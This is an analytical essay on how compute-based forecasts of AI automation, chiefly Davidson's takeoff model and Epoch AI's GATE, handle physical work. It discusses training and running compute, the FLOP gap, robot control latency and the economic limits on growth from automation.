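Davidson's main comparison across kinds of task uses language benchmarks. An extrapolation by Lukas Finnveden suggested that language models would need about four orders of magnitude more training compute to reach 90% on the hardest of a set of benchmarks than on the easiest. Davidson reduces this to three because training methods have since become more efficient. He then adds two because paid work is more varied than the benchmarks and not all of it involves language. Those two orders of magnitude are the closest his calculation comes to an allowance for physical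 work, and they also have to cover every other kind of variety.

Davidson also compares two systems of similar size. AlphaStar, which learned the video game StarCraft II partly by playing against versions of itself, took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-1, an early language model that learned from text, took about 10¹⁹. AlphaStar has 139 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and GPT-1 has 117 million, so trial and error used about 20,000 times as much computation for a network of nearly the same size. He reasons that if some jobs can only be automated by trial and error, the gap must exceed four orders of magnitude. The comparison is suggestive for physical work, where practice is an obvious way to learn, but StarCraft is played with a mouse and keyboard, so it doesn't show how much trial and error a job like plumbing would need.

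The evidence from human brains is even less relevant to physical work. *Takeoff speeds report* combines studies of brain volume and IQ to estimate that a brain with ten times the computing power would gain about 110 IQ points. Davidson thinks that is enough to go from doing less than 20% of cognitive tasks to doing nearly all of them, which implies a gap of one or two orders of magnitude. But Moravec used intelligence tests as his example of something easy for computers. The difference in computation between a low and a high score doesn't show how much more computation skilled manual work might require than either score. Davidson raises a similar objection himself, noting that calculators can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head.

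Some of the reasons he gives for a wide gap apply fairly well to plumbing. A system may have to train in simulation and then work in the real world. There may be few recordings of people doing the task. The task may, like driving, require much higher reliability than drafting an email. All of these could make physical work harder to automate than desk work.

Davidson fixes the requirement of the hardest task separately, at 10³⁶, so a wider gap can only lower the requirements of the easier tasks. AI then starts helping with research earlier, and full cognitive automation arrives sooner. Evidence that some tasks are unusually hard for machines can therefore bring the forecast forward, which is surely the wrong direction if the evidence is about the hardest tasks. In his case for a slow transition, Davidson suggests using the size of the gap to put a lower limit on the requirement of the hardest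 task, instead of letting that requirement limit the gap.

### GATE's single line of tasks

GATE's end point includes physical work under any definition, since T covers every task. The model converts compute into a share of automatable tasks with a function in three pieces:

- f = f₀, when C is at or below T / 10^Δ
- f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ, when C is between T / 10^Δ and T
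- f = 1, when C is above T

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upwards for any extra compute used to run the model. The share of tasks that AI can automate is f, which starts at f₀. Δ is the FLOP gap, over which f rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

By default, *GATE* sets T to 10^36.5, the largest training run at the start of 2025 to 5 × 10²⁵ (about 10^25.7), and the starting share to 10%. Users choose the gap indirectly, as a fraction of the distance between the largest run and T. That distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude and the default fraction is 0.55, so Δ is about 5.9 and automation starts to rise near 10^30.6. (A heading in the appendix gives the fraction as 0.52, which would move the starting point to about 10^30.9.) The function then gives these shares:

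| Effective compute of the largest run | Share of tasks automatable |
|---|---|
| 10^25.7 (start of 2025) | 10% |
| 10^30.6 | 10% |
| 10³² | 32% |
| 10³³ | 47% |
| 10³⁴ | 62% |
| 10³⁵ | 77% |
| 10³⁶ | 92% |
| 10^36.5 | 100% |

In the model, training runs have to grow about 70,000-fold from their 2025 size before AI can do anything new. At tenfold growth a year, that takes until late 2029. This long delay is hard to reconcile with studies cited in the same appendix, which suggest that AI systems of the time could already automate some tasks that older systems couldn't. The authors call their evidence on the gap weak and allow fractions from 0.4 to 0.8. At 0.8, automation would start to rise near 10^27.9.

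Once the rise begins, every order of magnitude adds about 15 percentage points, whatever the tasks are. The function therefore implies a physical premium only if someone decides where on the line the physical tasks are. If they are all at the end and make up a third of the economy, the hardest cognitive task would need about 10^34.3 and the hardest physical task 10^36.5, which makes m about 2.2. If physical tasks were a fifth of the economy, m would be 1.3, and if they were half, it would be 3.3. The premium calculated this way depends on how much of the economy is physical and on the width of the gap, and not on any facts about robots. If physical tasks are instead scattered along the line, with a legal task at the end, m is zero or negative.

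### Where the hardest task gets its number

GATE includes physical work, and its figure of 10^36.5 is half an order of magnitude above Davidson's 10³⁶, but the difference doesn't measure the extra compute that physical tasks need. *GATE* also takes its figure from Cotra, as a rough central estimate of what transformative AI needs. She wasn't estimating the compute required for every task in the economy, so neither GATE's figure nor Davidson's is based on the requirements of physical tasks.

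The units also differ. Cotra's estimates assume 2020 algorithms, as Davidson explains, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. The appendix doesn't mention a conversion, but it gives a rate of algorithmic progress of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or two orders of magnitude over five years. Converting would lower T to about 10^34.5. That reduction is about as large as the whole premium in the example where physical tasks are the last third of the economy.

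Automating the last tasks may also take something that effective compute doesn't measure. GATE's default ceiling on algorithmic efficiency is 10,000 times the 2025 level. Even at that ceiling, a training run of 10^36.5 effective FLOP needs 10^32.5 physical FLOP, or about 10³⁰ if extra inference compute makes up as much of the shortfall as the model allows. *GATE* cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), who find that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips can't remove delays between steps that have to happen in order. If physical tasks really are the hardest, they are the most exposed to this limit, which the projected dates don't account for.

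### Why GATE doesn't separate physical tasks

Erdil and colleagues' model treats all work alike, but they write that separating manual from cognitive tasks is likely to be "particularly consequential." AI has so far progressed more slowly in the physical world, and turning compute into physical work may follow different rules from turning it into cognitive work.

Epoch AI left the distinction between physical and other tasks out of GATE because it would make the model slower to solve and require highly speculative numbers. Epoch AI knows of no good measurements of how much physical tasks are worth relative to others, or of the main quantities that govern what robots can produce. It also says that GATE is more useful for broad patterns than for exact figures, and that the model assumes AI improves only through more computation and better algorithms.

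Caution about speculative numbers is understandable, but the model already includes T, which is also highly speculative, with a permitted range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. Leaving out m hides the guess about physical work inside T, where a user who moves the slider can't tell whether the change represents a harder legal problem or a harder plumbing job.

The missing economic measurement matters as well, because people's remaining tasks limit how much automation can raise output. Davidson gives a formula for the ceiling. If AI has automated a share x of tasks and supplies unlimited labour for them, while everyone moves to the tasks that are left, output can rise by at most a factor of

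(1 / (1 − x))^(1 + 1/|ρ|)

where ρ measures how badly tasks substitute for one another, and a larger |ρ| means that shortages bite harder. The formula ignores limits on capital. GATE's default for ρ is −0.65. If AI can do all desk work and physical tasks are half the economy, the labour side of GATE's economy can grow at most 5.8-fold. If physical tasks are a fifth of the economy, it can grow about 59-fold. The second economy has far more output to spend on chips and research, so it can reach the compute required for the remaining physical tasks sooner, even if that requirement is exactly the same in both.

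That calculation assumes workers can switch jobs instantly, so an accountant could become a plumber overnight. GATE makes the same assumption by default but calls it fairly aggressive. It also offers an extreme alternative, in which each worker can only ever do one task and leaves the workforce when AI takes it over. If workers can't move between jobs at all, the 5.8-fold limit falls to 2.9. Most accountants' ability to change jobs is presumably somewhere in between. Retraining probably matters more when the remaining jobs are physical, because desk work doesn't teach manual skills such as soldering, but a model that doesn't distinguish physical tasks from other tasks can't represent this.

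### The assumption that a hardest task exists

Davidson's and *GATE*'s forecasts both depend on some finite amount of compute being enough to automate the last task. One of Davidson's main assumptions is that some amount would have been enough in 2020 and that better algorithms only reduce it. *GATE* places a 2024 model by the economists Korinek and Suh in the same family because that model also lets systems with more training compute automate increasingly complex tasks.

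The sceptical note of 1976 expressed doubt that this holds for vision, and a modeller might doubt that it holds for dexterity. GATE's function has no setting for such a doubt. A user who thinks current methods can't produce a robot plumber at any scale can raise T from 10^36.5 to 10^41, the top of the permitted range, which delays full automation by four and a half years at tenfold growth a year. But a delay doesn't capture the user's view that current methods will never work, and the change also affects every other task. With the gap fraction held at 0.55, the point at which automation starts to rise moves from about 10^30.6 to 10^32.6, so a change meant to reflect doubt about plumbing also delays the automation of office work by two years.

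The models compare as follows, with Cotra's earlier threshold included for reference:

| Model | End point | Spread of training requirements | Treatment of physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI that transforms the economy | One threshold, with a wide range of uncertainty | No separate category |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks | 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP and all at 10³⁶, using 2020 algorithms; slightly lower for research | Perception and choice of action count as cognitive; the rest counts as equipment, with no training requirement |
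| GATE | AI that could automate all tasks | 10% of tasks at the start, then an even logarithmic spread from about 10^30.6 to 10^36.5 | On the same line as all other tasks, at no stated position |

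## Ways to give physical tasks their own requirement

Suppose a modeller believes that the hardest physical task needs a thousand times as much training compute as the hardest cognitive one, so that the physical premium, m, is 3. A model can represent this belief in at least five ways, which lead to very different forecasts. One multiplies the compute needed for full automation by a thousand, while another keeps that figure fixed and divides the compute needed for office work by a thousand.

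### The five options

All five start from GATE's curve, written here as F(C, T). It gives the share of tasks that AI can automate when the largest training run uses C effective FLOP and the hardest task needs T. With GATE's default settings the share stays at 10% until about 10^30.6 and reaches 100% at 10^36.5. Let p be the share of tasks that are physical. The options are:

1. Raise T. All tasks stay on one curve, which becomes F(C, 10^m × T).
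2. Put physical tasks last. The curve stays as F(C, T), and the modeller labels the final p of the line "physical".
3. Split the curve and add the premium above T. The automatable share becomes (1 − p) × F(C, T) + p × F(C, 10^m × T).
4. Split the curve and take the premium out of T. The share becomes (1 − p) × F(C, T / 10^m) + p × F(C, T).
5. Give physical tasks a second input, such as robot data, which grows at its own rate.

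The table shows the first four for p = 1/3 and m = 3. Both values are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. Raising T also widens the FLOP gap, because GATE sets the gap as a fraction of the distance between today's largest run and T. With the split curves, the gap stays at 5.9 orders of magnitude for both kinds of task.

| Effective compute of the largest run | GATE's curve, with or without physical tasks last | T raised | Premium above T | Premium taken out of T |
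|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 10% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| 10³⁰ | 10% | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| 10³² | 32% | 11% | 25% | 62% |
| 10³⁴ | 62% | 35% | 47% | 87% |
| 10³⁶ | 92% | 59% | 77% | 97% |
| 10^36.5 | 100% | 64% | 85% | 100% |
| 10³⁸ | 100% | 82% | 92% | 100% |
| 10^39.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Raising T is the easiest change, since GATE already has a slider for it, but it represents the belief poorly. The formula doesn't contain p, so a premium on 1% of tasks has the same effect as a premium on half of them. Raising T also delays the automation of office work. At 10³⁴ the automatable share falls from 62% to 35%, although the modeller has changed their mind about only a third of tasks.

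Putting physical tasks last changes no date at all. GATE's production function treats all tasks alike, so it makes no difference to output whether the last third consists of plumbing or of litigation. Nor can the modeller choose m freely, because the curve already determines it:

m = p × Δ / (1 − f₀)

where Δ is the FLOP gap and f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start. With a third of tasks physical, that comes to 2.2. To get 3, the modeller would have to call 45% of the economy physical, or widen the gap to 8.1 orders of magnitude. GATE allows a gap that wide, but automation would then start to rise at 10^28.4, and the curve would no longer be the one the modeller meant to keep.

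Adding the premium above T bends the curve in two places. The automated share of tasks rises by about 10 percentage points per order of magnitude of compute from 10^30.6, while AI automates only cognitive tasks. It rises by 15 points from 10^33.6, when AI starts to automate physical tasks too, and by only 5 points from 10^36.5, when all the cognitive tasks have been automated. In the middle stretch, reaching a given share takes one order of magnitude more compute than on GATE's original curve, because a third of the tasks (p) need three orders of magnitude more (m), and p × m = 1. Automating the last 15% of tasks, all of them physical, requires the final thousandfold increase in compute.

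That shape depends on an assumption beyond m. The premium applies only to the hardest tasks, so it sets where the physical curve ends but not where it begins. If the easiest physical tasks were no harder than the easiest desk tasks, both curves would start at 10^30.6, and at 10^36.5 AI could automate 90% of all tasks instead of 85%. Physical tasks could easily vary that much in difficulty, for example from shelf-stocking to pipe repair.

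Taking the premium out of T gives the same bent curve, shifted three orders of magnitude lower in compute. The compute needed for full automation stays at 10^36.5, and the compute needed for all cognitive work drops to 10^33.5. In a model with GATE's feedback loop, full automation might still arrive sooner, because automating cognitive work earlier raises output and pays for larger training runs.

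This option is also the most testable. The cognitive curve would start to rise at about 10^27.6, which tenfold annual growth reaches in late 2026, so a modeller could check it soon. The premium m is limited here too. If it were more than 4.9, the curve would have started to rise before 2025, and AI should already have been able to do more than GATE's 10% of cognitive tasks.

*GATE* notes that the model can take any function from compute to the automatable share. The first four options each produce such a function, so they shouldn't make the model much harder to solve. Epoch AI's concern about computing time is therefore a weak objection to a split curve, but its concern about speculative numbers still fully applies.

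GATE also has an optional add-on that can partly represent doubt about robots. It gives the simulated investors several possible automation curves, some of which level off below 100%, and the investors discard the wrong ones as automation proceeds. A modeller could include a curve that stops at 67%, for investors who suspect that AI will automate desk work but not physical tasks. This doubt can reduce their spending, but the add-on requires the true curve to reach 100%, so the doubt can never prove correct.

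### A second input

If robots lack practice data instead of compute, a physical task becomes automatable only when developers have enough of both. The simplest version takes the lesser of two shares:

physical share automatable = min[F(C, T), G(D)]

where D is the stock of robot data and G is an automation curve for data. If both inputs grow at steady rates, full automation arrives after whichever of these is longer:

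(log₁₀ T − log₁₀ C₀) / g  or  (log₁₀ D* − log₁₀ D₀) / h

Here D* is the amount of data the hardest physical task needs, D₀ is the amount available today, and g and h are the growth rates of compute and data in orders of magnitude per year.

If compute starts at GATE's level and grows tenfold a year, it reaches T in 10.8 years. In an invented example, the hardest physical task needs a million times today's robot data, and that data grows 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. Collecting enough data then takes 15 years, so robots that can do the task arrive about four years after AI that can do all desk work. Someone who saw only the delay might conclude that m was about 4.

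The two explanations give different delays when the growth of compute changes. If growth slows to half an order of magnitude a year, a true premium of 4.2 produces a delay of 8.4 years instead of 4.2. A data requirement then produces no delay, because the data is ready long before compute reaches T, which now takes 21.6 years. If compute grows faster instead, the true premium causes a shorter delay and the data requirement causes a longer one. Representing a shortage of data as a premium in FLOP therefore makes the modeled delay move in the wrong direction when compute growth changes.

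The formula assumes that compute can't replace data, which is probably too strict. Developers can spend compute on simulated practice, though how much of it carries over to a real kitchen has to be tested. This matters because real robots could take years to gather the same amount of experience. According to Cotra's report, the StarCraft program AlphaStar trained on 400,000 years of play, and OpenAI's Dota system trained on 7,000 years. Simulating that much play mainly takes compute, but a fleet of 10,000 real robots working around the clock would need 40 years to match AlphaStar's total and about eight months to match the Dota system's.

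Cotra starts from compute and works out how much experience a network of a given size needs. She acknowledges that training some of the systems she discusses might not yet be economically or logistically feasible. *GATE* says that leaving out data could make its predicted dates too early, especially for tasks that involve a body or physical experiments, and suggests adding data as an input that complements compute.

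A second input, such as data, can also affect investment. Suppose AI automates the easy tasks quickly and then stalls for lack of good data. Investors might lose interest, and compute would then grow more slowly, even if the remaining tasks needed only modest amounts of it. Neither GATE nor Davidson's model can produce this sequence from a data shortage, because neither includes data as an input.

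### Whether T already contains the premium

One objection to adding the premium of three orders of magnitude above T is that it counts the same difficulty twice. T is by definition the requirement for *all* tasks, so if the hardest task is physical, T already includes whatever makes that task hard for machines. Under this definition, the cognitive requirement should instead be T with the premium taken out.

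This is correct as a point about definitions. But GATE's default value for T comes from Cotra's 2020 report, so whether 10^36.5 includes extra compute for physical tasks depends on what her estimates cover.

Cotra asked what a single AI model trained in 2020 would need to be able to do to make the economy grow ten times as fast. She described two routes: the model could automate a wide range of jobs, which would require it to be a fairly close substitute for an arbitrary human, or it could be an automated scientist that speeds up research. Automating jobs would presumably include a good deal of physical work, but automating research needn't include any beyond laboratory bench work. Since either route is enough, her requirement is that of the easier one, whereas T is supposed to be the requirement of the hardest task. An estimate of her requirement can therefore be far too low for T.

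She based her estimates on six "anchors", each a comparison with something in biology. Three of them use a network about the size of a brain and differ in the required length of experience, which she calls the effective horizon.

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Coverage of physical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | Everything a person learns, but nothing that is inborn |
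| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | Includes repetitive handwork in factories |
| Genome | Brain's speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | The inherited ability to learn, for any kind of skill |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | No separate allowance |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | The ability to learn new skills of any kind |
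| Evolution | Nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | All animal perception and movement |

The evolution anchor is the clearest case of an estimate that already includes physical skills. Ahuja and Schmidt, who re-examined it in a 2023 mentorship project, describe it as an estimate of the computation done by all animals. Most of those animals spent their lives sensing and moving. A modeller who set T to 10⁴¹, the top of GATE's permitted range, and then added more compute for dexterity would count dexterity twice.

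The lifetime anchor is less complete because, like Erdil's lifetime estimate, it leaves out whatever evolution had already built in. Epoch AI's explainer describes the anchor as the computation a brain performs while maturing to an adult, which includes learning to walk and hold a spoon.

GATE's default of 10^36.5 lies between the medium-horizon and long-horizon medians, and Cotra says the brain-sized networks influence her views the most. So the default is only as reliable as the estimates based on those networks. The estimates account for physical skill in one respect, because they base the network's size on the whole brain, including the parts that control movement. Cotra gives the network about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. When she checks how often it must update each second, she considers the reaction times of fighter pilots as well as the speed of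 human speech and reading.

The long estimate requires so much compute because of its horizon, which has little to do with physical dexterity. Cotra expects a long horizon mainly because a transformative system would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Plumbers and lawyers both need that ability. She thinks natural selection honed it over hundreds of millions of generations, in animals that took months or years to reproduce, and she points to dogs that learn to herd sheep or guide the blind.

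Manual skill needs comparatively little compute. Cotra lists tying knots, painting, gluing and folding among the jobs that a short-horizon system could do. She explains that factories had found them hard to automate because each instance differs slightly from the last, so a fixed movement won't work. She also imagines a simulated body with many complicated joints that earns a reward for moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move at all is extremely complex but gives quick feedback, and the long-horizon part, learning which direction to go, is very simple.

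Her formula shows what a premium of 3 would involve:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the network does per second of experience, H is the horizon and P is the number of parameters. K and α describe how quickly the experience needed grows with the network's size. In her example of a system that learns a new video game as fast as a person, she uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. If P grows in proportion to F, a thousandfold difference between two tasks requires a network about 46 times larger, a horizon a thousand times longer, or a thousand times as much experience for a network of the same size.

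The first two ways are hard to believe for plumbing, because the network is already as big as a brain, and balance and grip give feedback within seconds. Erdil's version of the paradox would imply roughly a thousandfold increase in K, since he thinks machines have much worse algorithms than the brain for evolutionarily old skills. Cotra doesn't vary K by skill. To allow for artificial networks being worse than brains, she raises F by the same amount for every ability, about one order of magnitude.

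The double-counting argument seems right about the definition of T but mostly wrong about GATE's default value of 10^36.5. That value covers a brain's worth of computation and a long apprenticeship, but not the special disadvantage in dexterity that a physical premium is meant to represent. A modeller who keeps the default can reasonably add much of the premium on top, but one who chose T by considering the hardest job in the economy should take the premium out of T instead.

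Nobody has to choose one extreme. If λ is the fraction of the premium that T doesn't yet contain, then

physical requirement = T × 10^(λm)

cognitive requirement = T / 10^((1 − λ)m)

With m = 3 and λ = 0.5, all cognitive work needs 10³⁵ and full automation needs 10³⁸. A different λ would raise or lower both requirements by the same factor, so the dispute about double counting doesn't affect the thousandfold gap between them.

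Davidson suggests that users who expect automation to create new kinds of work should include those tasks in "all tasks" when they set the requirement for full automation. If accountants who lose their jobs invent new hands-on services, the hardest task to automate may be one that doesn't exist yet, and T will depend on how long automation takes. A requirement fixed in advance can't capture that dependence, with or without a premium.

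### How a harder last task can speed up the first ones

Raising T has a stranger effect in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. The model includes a "wake-up" point, when AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks, at which investors recognise AI's value and spending on it accelerates. Users set the requirement for automating 100% of cognitive tasks and the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100%, and the model calculates the requirements for other percentages.

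Suppose a modeller decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, but keeps his estimate for the first 20% of tasks. The requirement for 100% rises from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹, so the gap between the 20% and 100% requirements must widen from four orders of magnitude to seven to keep the 20% requirement at 10³². The model then brings the wake-up point forward by about two and a half years, even though the modeller's view of easy tasks hasn't changed.

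A critic of the model traced this to a few lines of its code. The code divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale and uses the same step size to place the tasks below 20%. The 50% mark is four steps below the top, the 20% mark seven, the 10% mark eight and a half, the 5% mark nine and a half, and the bottom ten and a half. When the gap widens from four orders of magnitude to seven, each step grows from 0.57 orders of magnitude to 1. Because the 20% mark stays fixed, the longer steps lower every mark below it.

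The critic also wrote an alternative version, in which the requirements for the easiest tasks are fixed fractions of the 20% requirement. The table compares the results, in effective FLOP:

| Share of cognitive tasks | Davidson's defaults | Top raised, gap unchanged | Top raised, 20% held fixed | Top raised, rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ | 10³⁹ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^36.7 | 10³⁵ | 10^36.7 |
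| 20% | 10³² | 10³⁵ | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^34.1 | 10^30.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^33.6 | 10^29.5 | 10^30.6 |
| Where automation starts | 10³⁰ | 10³³ | 10^28.5 | 10³⁰ |

Interpolating between the 5% and 10% marks puts the wake-up point at about 10^30.7 with Davidson's defaults and 10^29.7 after the change, a tenfold drop. With the 20% mark fixed, widening the gap by one order of magnitude lowers the wake-up requirement by about a third of an order of magnitude. Earlier investment then makes compute grow faster, so the 20% milestone also arrives sooner, although its requirement is unchanged.

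The effect can also occur when the 20% requirement is higher. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's preferred settings put full cognitive automation at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a gap of two orders of magnitude between the 20% and 100% requirements. Changing these to 10³³ FLOP and five orders of magnitude multiplies the 20% requirement by about three and the 100% requirement by over 3,000, but the wake-up point still comes earlier.

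Davidson's design has some justification. If tasks beyond the 20% mark turn out to vary widely in difficulty, that is some reason to expect the easier ones to vary widely too. A physical premium concerns only one group of tasks that are unusually hard for machines, so it doesn't support the same inference. Learning that pipe repair needs more compute is no reason to revise an estimate of how early AI can transcribe a meeting.

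The rewritten code keeps the early milestones where they were and lengthens the period between 20% and 100% automation to 11 years, compared with about 8.6 in the original code with the same inputs. But it doesn't fully confine the extra compute requirement to physical tasks either. The requirement for 50% automation still rises by the full three orders of magnitude. If only the last third of tasks were difficult, the halfway task would be ordinary desk work, and its requirement shouldn't change. Only a split curve raises the requirement for physical tasks without affecting the rest.

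The distortion also works in reverse. Suppose AI that can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP needs only a clever trick to do all the others, so that the gap almost disappears. In Davidson's version, making the hardest tasks easier in this way delays the wake-up point by three years, because the requirements for the easy tasks bunch up just below 10³² FLOP, and brings full cognitive automation forward by a little over a year. In the rewritten version, the wake-up point doesn't move and full cognitive automation comes 3.4 years earlier. Entering a breakthrough in dexterity as a lower T and a narrower gap would produce the same distortion.

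In Davidson's model, widening the gap makes full cognitive automation arrive sooner if every other setting stays fixed, which is a further assumption. Whatever makes the later tasks hard may also make it harder for AI on one task to compensate for a shortage of people on another, and may leave firms unwilling to pay for systems that are expensive to run. When the critic widened the gap to seven orders of magnitude, made research tasks poorer substitutes for one another and removed the option of trading training compute for runtime compute, full automation came later. Plumbing could be similar, because awkward spaces and costly mistakes would affect both the training requirement and the price of using a robot.

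The effect of adding a physical premium by raising T therefore depends on how the model fills in the rest of its curve. In GATE, a thousandfold increase delays the first new automation by 1.35 orders of magnitude. In Davidson's model, it delays the start by three orders of magnitude if the gap stays the same, but brings it forward by one and a half if the user holds the 20% mark fixed. A physical premium belongs in his model only under his broad definition of cognitive work. To check the effect, a user can list the requirements at several points on the curve before and after the change. If the requirements for office tasks have changed, the adjustment no longer represents a belief about physical work alone.

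## Compute to train a skill and compute to run it

A physical premium raises the compute needed to train a robot plumber. Running the robot also takes compute for every hour it works, which limits how many robots can operate at once. If the largest training run falls short of what plumbing requires, there are no robot plumbers, however many spare chips the world has. If the training run is large enough but each robot needs a thousand chips to operate, a million spare chips will run a thousand robots. Those robots would work alongside millions of human plumbers, and the number of robots would grow with the supply of chips.

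The claim that robots need a lot of compute can mean either of these things.

### What a digital worker costs in GATE

GATE counts AI's contribution to a task in "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the compute spent on running AI there, divided by the running cost of one worker. With *GATE*'s default settings, that cost is

R = 10^(15 + 9i) × max(1, Cᵢ / C_T)²

Here R is measured in effective FLOP per year, i is the task's position on the line from 0 to 1, Cᵢ is the task's training requirement, and C_T is the size of the largest training run. If the largest run meets the requirement, the second factor is 1, so R depends only on i and rises by nine orders of magnitude from the easiest task to the hardest.

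GATE starts in 2025 with about 10²⁸ effective FLOP a year available for running AI. The last column of the table is for the case where all of this compute goes to one task.

| Position on the line | Running cost of one worker (FLOP per year) | H100 chips per worker | Workers that 10²⁸ FLOP a year could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 10¹⁵ | 0.00000003 | 10 trillion |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.001 | 300 million |
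| 1 (hardest) | 10²⁴ | about 30 | 10,000 |

At roughly $30,000 a chip, the AI equivalent of one worker on the hardest task needs about $1 million of hardware. GATE assumes that chips wear out at 30% a year, so replacing them would cost about $300,000 a year before electricity, which is more than most plumbers charge. On these numbers, people would still do nearly all of the hardest job after an AI had been trained well enough to do it, until chips or algorithms improved.

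The range of nine orders of magnitude runs from the character-recognition program described earlier to an estimate of the brain's speed, raised by one to two orders of magnitude because brains are efficient. Neither end is based on robots. A legal task at the top of the range would take as much compute to run as a plumbing task there.

In GATE, a task's position also determines both how much compute it takes to train and how much it takes to run, so the tasks that need the most training always need the most compute to run. Real skills may not follow this pattern. Balance, for example, might take an enormous amount of practice to learn but very little computation to use. A modeller who gives physical tasks their own training curve therefore also has to choose how much compute they need to run.

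### Trading one kind of compute for the other

The squared factor in the formula determines how much extra running compute GATE requires to make up for too little training compute. If the largest training run is ten times too small for a task, AI can still do the task with 100 times the usual running compute. GATE caps this increase at 100,000-fold, so extra running compute can make up for a training shortfall of at most 2.5 orders of magnitude, or about 316-fold. Four of the five orders of magnitude of extra running compute come from letting a system work longer or try more answers. The fifth comes from giving up overtraining, which is extra training that developers do so that a model needs less compute to run.

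With the default T of 10^36.5, the hardest task becomes possible once the largest training run reaches 10³⁴ FLOP. But running one worker would then take 10²⁹ FLOP a year, ten times the total compute available for running AI in GATE in 2025. The exchange can therefore make a task possible well before there is enough compute to run it.

*GATE* illustrates the tradeoff between compute for training and compute at run time with a chess engine that searches more moves ahead and with language models that produce many candidate answers and keep the best. A robot holding a slipping wrench doesn't have the time that a chess engine has for this extra computation.

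*SENTINEL* (2025) describes a humanoid robot whose neural network turns written instructions into whole-body movement. The network runs on a single consumer graphics card at 50 steps a second, while a simpler controller inside the robot adjusts the joints 200 times a second. In simulation, the physics can pause until the network finishes computing, but the real robot carries on with its last action in the meantime. Each step lasts 20 milliseconds, so if a network already needed all of that time, making it run 100,000 times longer would stretch each step to about 33 minutes.

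More chips can partly overcome this. A hundred copies of the network could each propose a grip within the same 20 milliseconds. But the robot would still have to choose the best grip before its hand moved, and a grip can't be checked the way a proof can, so the robot would need a fast and accurate prediction of how the pipe will respond.

Only part of the delay comes from the network. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports measurements from a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The network took 62 milliseconds to produce its actions, in ten rounds of refinement. Getting the image from the camera to the computer took about 50 milliseconds, and the arm took another 15 to respond to a command. The total was roughly 127 milliseconds from image to movement, so an infinitely fast network would remove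 about half the delay. The paper's remedy is to cut the ten rounds to two. This is the reverse of GATE's exchange, because the developers are trying to use less running compute for each action.

Many robot designs work at two speeds. In *LeVERB* (2025), a model that interprets images and instructions runs ten times a second and passes its output to a separate model that moves the joints 50 times a second. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists about a dozen similar systems. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) goes further and takes the large model out of the control loop, so a bigger model doesn't slow the robot's reactions. The fast part works from slightly out-of-date output, reportedly without any loss.

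So a robot can use the exchange for some of its work. A plumber can spend ten minutes deciding which joint to cut, and a robot could spend a lot of computation on the same decision. But it wouldn't have time to do that while the joint is coming apart in its hand. If Moravec and Erdil are right that fast perception and control are the hard part of physical work, the exchange helps least with that part.

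Suppose a legal task and a plumbing task have the same training requirement, so the physical premium m is zero. If only the legal task can use extra running compute, AI can do it with a training run up to 2.5 orders of magnitude smaller. Plumbing would then be automated up to two and a half years later if training compute grows tenfold a year. I would treat that as an upper limit, because the planning half of plumbing can also use extra running compute and the legal work would be ruinously expensive at first.

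### Restrepo's economy

Running cost is at the centre of an economic model by Pascual Restrepo of Yale. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, writes the amount of each kind of work that the economy gets done as

X = L + Q / α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute devoted to that work, and α is the compute it takes to replicate one unit of human labour. While nobody knows how to make a computer do the work, α is infinite. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, and that the economy's total compute grows without limit.

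The model has no training requirement. Each kind of work has a date on which α becomes finite, and a model like GATE could in principle supply that date. For physical work, Restrepo assumes that computers can control machines, and he counts energy along with computation in Q where necessary. The model has no separate term for the cost of building the machines.

He calls work a "bottleneck" if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of a little more of it, does too. His examples include producing energy and feeding people. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, but people don't become idle. They move to whichever of their tasks would take the most compute to replicate, and their wage settles at the value of the compute they save. If H is the compute needed to replicate everyone's work, labour's share of income can be no more than

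H / (Q + H)

which falls towards zero as Q grows. An expensive-to-run robot plumber therefore means a well-paid human plumber, whose wage still becomes a negligible part of a much larger economy.

Restrepo's two paths to that economy correspond closely to the two kinds of compute. On the first path, the compute to run AI is scarce, so AI takes over a worker's tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least compute, and wages move smoothly. On the second, compute is plentiful but know-how is scarce, so firms automate each task as soon as they can. Plumbers would then earn a growing premium until robots could do their last task, when their wages would drop.

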